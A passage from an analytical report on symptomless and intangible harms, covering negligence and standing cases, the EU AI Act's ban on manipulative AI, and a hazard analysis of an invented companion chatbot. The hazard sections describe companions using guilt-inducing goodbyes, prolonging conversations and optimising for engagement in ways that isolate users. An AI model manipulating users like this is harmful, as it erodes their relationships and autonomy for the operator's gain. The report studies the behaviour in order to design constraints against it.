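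She compared them with coffee tasters who lose a little of their sense of taste through someone's negligence. Most people would never notice the difference, but the tasters could no longer do their jobs, and she thought a court would readily accept that they had suffered an injury. The company also argued that its agreement with the trade union, not the antibody, had kept the men from their old jobs. She answered that the agreement was a response to the men's physical condition, and that they would have had to avoid the salts even without the agreement.

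The decisions are consistent if the test is whether a physical change leaves the particular person appreciably worse off in health, capability or physical capacity to enjoy life. The change must make some real difference to what her body can do or is likely to suffer, even if she does not feel it or know about it.

| Change | Symptoms in normal life | Effect on health or capability | Damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
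| Scarred lungs (*Cartledge*) | None yet | Less reserve during exertion, more vulnerability to disease | Yes |
| Pleural plaques (*Rothwell*) | None | None | No |
| Platinum sensitisation (*Dryden*) | None without further exposure | The worker has to avoid certain jobs | Yes |

### Losing an option without being hurt

On this test, even a painless change can count as damage merely because it takes away something a person could do before. A pianist who loses a little flexibility in one finger may never notice it while cooking or typing, but be unable to play the pieces she played for a living.

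It is hard to decide how much the option has to matter to the person who loses it. Johnson Matthey asked about a worker who was about to retire, or who no longer wanted that kind of job. Lady Black said that this would affect the amount of compensation, not whether there was an injury. But she had also stressed that working with platinum was part of these men's ordinary lives. If dust from the factory sensitised a neighbour, such as a librarian who had never thought of working with platinum, Lady Black's answer about the retiring worker suggests that the librarian would have an injury worth almost nothing, while her remarks about ordinary life suggest that the librarian may have no injury. The law firm Keoghs, in *Platinum Salts and the Symptomless Injury* (2018), found the reasoning hard to follow and its implications unclear, and warned insurers to expect more claims over sensitisation.

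Lady Black's answer to the company's question is useful for slow changes, because people often stop wanting what they can no longer have. If a worker counted as injured only while he still wanted the job, a man who gradually came to dislike factory work would have no injury. Under her approach he is still injured, though he may receive less money.

The decision does not cover a loss of convictions or character. Lady Black was considering changes to the body, and English courts normally require a recognised psychiatric illness before awarding damages in negligence for purely mental harm. If a careless driver injures a man's brain and he becomes cold and impulsive, a court can compensate him for the change in his personality because it follows from a physical injury. Oddly, he would probably have no claim in negligence if years of contact with a careless company had made him equally cold without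 causing any illness.

### False alerts in unread files

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) was an American case about non-physical harm. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that alerted them when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. The company compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of such an alert, and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

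Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people, arguing that it had broken a federal law that requires credit agencies to use reasonable procedures to make their files accurate. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of these people. The other 6,332 had alerts in their files, but there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent the alerts to anyone in that period.

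People can sue for damages in a US federal court only if they have suffered a "concrete" harm, and a breach of the law is not enough by itself. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to others had suffered such a harm, and that the 6,332 whose alerts it had kept to itself had not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the first group with victims of defamation, who have long been able to sue over false statements made to others. He compared an unsent alert with an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

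The 6,332 people also argued that they had faced a risk that TransUnion would send the alerts later. Kavanaugh replied that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it, but does not by itself justify damages. The outcome would have been different if the risk had come true or had caused some separate harm, such as distress. But he noted that there was no evidence these people had known about the alerts, so they could hardly have been distressed by them.

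Under the decision, people can be harmed without knowing it. The 1,853 did not each have to prove that they knew about the report or had lost a loan because of it. They are like the man whose friends mock him behind his back, since what mattered was what other people had been told. The other group is like a man whose friend writes down an insult and shows it to nobody. In this report's terms, the majority thought that TransUnion might have wronged this group without harming them.

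Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that breaching a duty owed to an individual had traditionally been enough for that person to sue. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, thought that the risk to the 6,332 was real enough. Her view has some merit, because TransUnion's business was selling credit reports and it had sent out reports on almost 23 per cent of the class in only seven months. A person with a false alert was in some danger whenever she applied for credit, much as a sensitised worker was in danger whenever he went near platinum salts. The sensitised workers had the stronger case in one respect, because they had already had to give up their jobs. But most of the 6,332 did not know about the alerts, so they could not have taken precautions.

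### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Claims for damages usually come after the damage, and someone has to notice enough to bring them. Regulators can act earlier. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority that wanted to apply the ban would have to show four things:

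1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

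The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if the victims noticed nothing. Recital 29, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes techniques that people are not consciously aware of, or cannot resist even when they are aware of them. Under the same recital, the company need not have intended the harm. Harm only has to be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before it happens.

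The same recital mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time". The phrase appears in a passage about systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, which Article 5(1)(b) bans separately. But both bans use the term "significant harm", and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat cumulative effects as relevant to whether a harm is significant. Other factors are how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. So a company could not defend a system just by showing that no single conversation did much damage. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

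In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel discomfort and stress, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm, because it is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The Commission can easily judge the overall harm here because almost everyone agrees that it is better not to smoke.

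Suppose an authority suspects a companion app of gradually isolating its users so that they will keep paying for it. The third condition refers to a decision, but isolation can result from hundreds of small ones, such as not ringing a friend one evening. Few users could say which of these they would have made differently. Comparing groups would work better. If the company had randomly given some users a more possessive version of the app, and those users saw their friends less and became depressed more often, that would be strong evidence of the influence and the harm. The Act refers to distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", which could allow this kind of proof. The authority would still need evidence that the techniques were manipulative or deceptive, since an app can harm people without being either.

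An individual user would find it harder to get compensation. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority, but the Act does not give victims a right to damages, so they have to rely on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software and includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user might have a claim under it if she could show that the app was defective and had caused her depression, but not if she had only lost her old friends and interests.

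It is also unclear whether the ban covers changes in a person's values. The recital says significant harms include, "in particular", sufficiently serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The words "in particular" leave room for other harms, and an authority might argue that losing control of one's own convictions is one of them. But the Act treats impaired decision-making and significant harm as separate conditions, so if an app covertly manipulated a woman into changing her political views without affecting her health or finances, an authority that proved the manipulation would still have to prove significant harm.

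## How can a hazard analysis include losses that nobody reports?

Courts and regulators usually deal with a product after people have started using it. The designers of a companion app could look for slow damage earlier, but their hazard analysis would have to include losses that the user never reports. A constructed example can show whether STPA is able to include them.

Owen is 34 and has just moved to a city where he knows nobody. He starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, for company until he makes friends. He plans to keep playing football on Wednesdays and ringing his brother on Sundays. A year later he has given up football and rings his brother every couple of months. He says that people are hard work and that he hasn't been this happy for years, and he gives the app five stars.

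Owen and his app are invented, but the app's behaviour is based on *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which describes 18 traits that might make companions harmful. Knox and colleagues collected the traits from reported incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. They describe their account of each trait's causes and harms as speculative and want others to test it.

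### Stating the loss

The analysts write the loss as "the user's values or relationships change in ways they would have rejected at the start". It passes the four-part test for intangible losses:

- **Bearer:** Owen. His brother may lose something too, but that would be a separate entry.
- **Valued thing:** his ties to other people, and his wish to keep them up.
- **Baseline:** how those ties would have developed over the same year without the app, or with a better-designed one.
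- **Observable sign:** he sees and speaks to fewer people in a typical week.

The baseline shows whether the app changed anything, and Owen's starting values show whether the change was for the worse. If he stopped playing football on Wednesdays because of a knee injury, the app didn't cause that loss.

Both comparisons in the baseline come from Knox and colleagues, who think a person is harmed if they are worse off than in either one. Suppose Owen's well-being is 60 with the app, and would have been 50 without it and 70 with a better version. By this standard, the app harmed him, even though he is better off than he would have been without it. The standard is demanding, since almost any product could be better, and it fits poorly with Knox and colleagues' statement that failing to benefit someone is not a harm. But it is practical, because a company can build the better version and compare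 the two.

Some evidence suggests that the observable sign is sensible. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At that point, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The associations were small. One standard deviation more involvement went with about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people. The researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of other people.

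### From a hazard to constraints

The designers control what the companion does, but not Owen's job, neighbours or brother, which also affect whether he becomes isolated. The analysts therefore write the hazard as "the companion draws its user away from contact with other people".

Knox and colleagues cite an analysis of popular companion apps in which users who said goodbye commonly got manipulative replies. Some replies appealed to guilt, some hinted at what the user would miss, and some implied that the user needed permission to leave. Guilt may work especially well because companions appeal to people's urge to look after someone as well as their need for attachment, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Knox and colleagues suggest that this behaviour could come from training companions to keep people engaged, or from training text that often depicts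 jealous lovers.

Next, the analysts draw a control loop. The controller in the loop chooses commands using a process model, which is its representation of the situation.

| Part of the loop | In Owen's case |
|---|---|
| Controller | The companion software |
| Control actions | Sending a message, raising a topic, ending a conversation |
| Controlled process | The conversation, and through it how Owen spends his evening |
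| Feedback | His replies, his ratings and the time he spends in the app |
| Process model | An estimate of what Owen likes |

The product team is a second controller, above the software. It decides what the training rewards, and its feedback is the same ratings and hours, averaged over all users. Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not imply obedience, so calling Owen's evening a "controlled process" does not mean the software dictates it. Owen can close the app, just as pilots sometimes disregard air traffic control.

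An unsafe control action needs a source, a type, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. Here are two, both linked to the hazard above:

1. The companion sends a message that appeals to guilt or jealousy when Owen says he is leaving to see other people.
2. The companion carries on a conversation for too long when Owen has said that he needs to ring his brother.

Anyone who read the guilt-inducing message would see the problem, but the overlong conversation may consist entirely of friendly, interesting messages and be unsafe only because of the context.

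A loss scenario explains how such an action could happen. Suppose the team trains each new version of the companion on ratings and time spent in the app. One Sunday, Owen mentions that he should ring his brother. The software brings up a film they discussed last week, because topics like that have kept him talking before. Forty minutes later it is too late to ring. Owen enjoyed the chat and rates it highly, so the software now estimates that he likes long conversations on Sundays. The team sees ratings rise across all its users and keeps the new version. After a few months of this, Owen's brother stops expecting the call.

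The analysts can now write constraints:

- The companion must not appeal to guilt, jealousy or fear of missing out when a user leaves.
- The companion must let a conversation end when the user has said that he has something else to do.
- The product team must not approve a change on the strength of ratings and time in the app alone.
- If the companion does draw users away from other people, the company must detect this and correct it.

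Knox and colleagues suggest that a well-designed companion might reply "Enjoy your time with friends!" The constraints leave the wording open, since Leveson and Thomas advise against prescribing a solution this early. A tester could check the first two constraints with a few hundred simulated goodbyes. The last constraint is much harder to meet, because the company would get no feedback through the control loop that it had a problem.

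### Why satisfaction is misleading feedback

Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect when the aircraft is skidding. By the same reasoning, Owen's company needs to know three things that it cannot learn from his ratings: whether his ties to other people have weakened, whether the companion contributed, and whether he would have objected at the start.

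Users' ratings can even improve while the loss occurs. Suppose Owen initially wants to spend 40 per cent of his free evenings with the companion, but the app works best for people who spend 80 per cent. He takes one point off a perfect 10 for every 10 percentage points between his ideal and that figure, so he rates the app 6. Each month, his ideal moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 80 per cent. After twelve months, the gap has shrunk from 40 points to about 11 (40 × 0.9¹²), his ideal is 69 per cent, and his rating is 8.9. The app has not changed, and by his original standard it still deserves a 6.

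A rating may therefore rise because the product suits the user better or because the user has adapted to the product. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because they all have the same defect. They also come only from people who still use the app. In Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI, and a company would not learn why from its ratings.

Training on human approval can build the problem into the software. Sharma and colleagues found that users liked potentially disempowering conversations more than usual. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Knox and colleagues compare designing for what users want at the moment to handing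 a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking.

The handbook gives an encouraging example of missing feedback. Pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz because its software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when a real aircraft stops. Without it, they braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to add the dip, rather than strengthen the pedals or blame the pilots. In Owen's app, no single signal would supply all the missing feedback, but several could each supply part of it.

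### Substitutes for satisfaction

| Substitute | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded statement of aims | Nothing alone, but it fixes the starting point | Values that Owen did not think to mention | His time, and the risk that asking changes the answer |
| Periodic comparison with it | Changes he has forgotten or not noticed | What caused them | A sensitive record that someone has to protect |
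| People close to him | Changes in how he behaves | Whatever they don't see, or have got used to | His privacy and theirs |
| Comparison groups | The companion's average effect | Which users it affected | Many participants and a long wait |
| Limits on the means of influence | Nothing, but they block some causes in advance | Damage done by permitted means | Features that some users enjoy |

**A recorded statement** should cover more than what Owen feels like doing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Owen's ratings mostly reflect his short-term wants, while ringing his brother belongs with his commitments. He could also record preferences about what his preferences should become and how they should form, which *Recognising the importance of preference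 change* (2022) calls meta-preferences and preference-change preferences. For example, he might be happy for the companion to talk him out of his shyness, but not for it to make him feel guilty for going out.

Kanwal and Tran warn that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. A questionnaire that begins with questions about family may lead Owen to care more about his family, or at least to say he does. Using the same neutral questions every time would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

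**A periodic comparison** works best if Owen answers the questions again before he sees his old answers, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. He might find that he wrote "ring Sam every Sunday" and has not done so since March. He can't tell from the comparison whether the app was responsible, and he may dismiss his old answer as sentimental.

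**People close to the user** can notice what he doesn't. Owen's brother, for example, knows how often Owen calls. But Owen may lose touch with the people who would notice, so he would need to choose someone at the start and give them permission to get in touch if he goes quiet.

**Comparison groups** are the only listed substitute that gives good evidence about causes. The two parts of Owen's baseline correspond to two control groups, one without a companion and one with a better-designed version. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar design, with one group using a neutral chatbot and another using no chatbot.

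A trial that finds no effect may have been too short or too small to detect one. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, it would reliably detect only differences of 0.4 or more. To detect a difference of 0.1, it would need 1,600 in each group. A large company could run a trial of that size and follow people for a year.

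Researchers can also ask people to stop using a product for a while. Knox and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised. A month's break would let some of Owen's fellow users compare life with and without the companion, as the self-torturer could by turning his dial back to 0.

**Limits on the means of influence** apply whatever the outcome. Examples include the bans on guilt-inducing messages and on prolonging conversations, and a rule against rewarding time in the app during training would be another. Enforcing them doesn't require proof that Owen's values changed for the worse. But a companion could obey every rule and still replace his friends by being better company. Knox and colleagues worry that constant friendliness may make people less tolerant of friction with others,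 and a ban on manipulation wouldn't prevent that.

### Is it paternalistic to call this a loss?

Owen is an adult who knows that he has given up football and prefers his life as it is. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him to do anything. He also thought that people need room to try different ways of living. A year spent mostly with a chatbot could be one of them.

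Joel Feinberg developed this position in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for the adult's own good. He accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is not substantially voluntary, or when time is needed to find out whether it is. Knox and colleagues cite an earlier volume by Feinberg for their definition of harm, but he did not think a harm that people voluntarily accept gives the law a reason to interfere.

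Owen's earlier self has no obvious authority over him either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when someone's values genuinely change, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. So neither Owen now nor the man who moved to the city is right merely because of when he spoke. Taken literally, the wording of the loss would also cover changes for the better, such as getting over a prejudice.

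Most of the constraints bind the company and not Owen, which is part of the answer. He can still talk all night to a companion that never tries to make him feel guilty. Mill's principle protects people from compulsion, but it doesn't give a company the right to manipulate them. This answer is weaker when a user wants the behaviour that a constraint forbids. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and an adult may choose it for fun. Feinberg's approach suggests making the limit a default that adults can switch off once they understand its purpose.

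Mill's bridge example is a precedent for periodic comparison. He allowed an official to hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. A man who already knows about the danger may cross. Showing Owen his old answers is this kind of warning, as long as he is free to ignore it. If he reads them, considers how the change happened and still approves of it, the company should leave him alone.

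Blocking every change in people's preferences would go too far. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to a system changing their preferences, and proposes that the system learn which changes they want. A voluntary statement of aims therefore largely avoids the charge of paternalism. Comparison groups also avoid it if they only produce information. A worried brother may not, because he can pressure Owen in ways a questionnaire can't.

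### The surveillance that detection requires

To find out whether Owen is withdrawing from other people, the company would have to know whom he sees, how often, and what he says about them. It would hold a record of his friendships while profiting from the time he spends away from his friends. He might also confide less if he knew software was checking him for signs of decline. Knox and colleagues recommend tracking signs such as social withdrawal, and acknowledge that this requires carefully protecting users' privacy.

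Existing privacy protections make slow change harder to see. They limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, and nobody could tell from any one of Owen's conversations that he used to ring his brother every week.

Monitoring individuals would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that an app has a million users and is drawing 1 per cent of them away from other people. A detector finds 80 per cent of those users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about six out of seven warnings would be wrong.

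Limits on the means of influence avoid nearly all of this, since testers can use simulated users instead of reading anyone's messages. Comparison groups need personal data, but only from volunteers who agree to provide it for a fixed period. Owen could keep his statement of aims on his own phone and do the comparison there, so that the company never sees it. The company would then learn nothing about his case and would have to rely on trials to improve its product. Asking his brother does not avoid the problem, because another person would then be helping to watch him.

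### Who decides what a good self is?

Knox and colleagues recommend that companions encourage time with friends and family. This is good advice for Owen as he was at the start, but it would be bad for someone whose family is cruel to her, and tiresome for someone who is happy living alone. A designer who builds it in has decided that a good life includes plenty of people. Rismani and colleagues note that people agree a plane crash is unacceptable but don't all agree on which outcomes of AI systems are.

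Sharma and colleagues object to training AI assistants to embody "good" values chosen in advance. They think each person has to discover her own values, and that even a well-meaning assistant risks disempowering her if it substitutes its judgement for hers. A company that replaced a possessive AI companion with an insistently wholesome one could therefore cause a version of the loss it was trying to prevent.

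Measuring against Owen's own statement answers much of this objection. The hermit can write that he wants to be left in peace, and his companion then has no reason to send him to a football club. But the designers still choose the questions, and a form with six questions about friendship and none about solitude would favour some answers. The objection applies more strongly to comparison groups, because researchers must decide which outcomes are worse before they can say that a companion did harm.

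Limits on the means of influence require the fewest assumptions about how Owen should live, but still require some. Friends do sometimes make each other feel guilty, and a friend who says "you never come out any more" may be helping Owen. Anyone who would ban such remarks from a companion has to think they are different when they come from a product whose maker earns more if Owen stays in.

Leaving the companion as it is would also favour one way of spending an evening, because the app rewards long sessions, and Owen had no say in that. The only feedback the company asks him for now is a star rating. It could publish its questions and its limits, and let users and outsiders challenge them.
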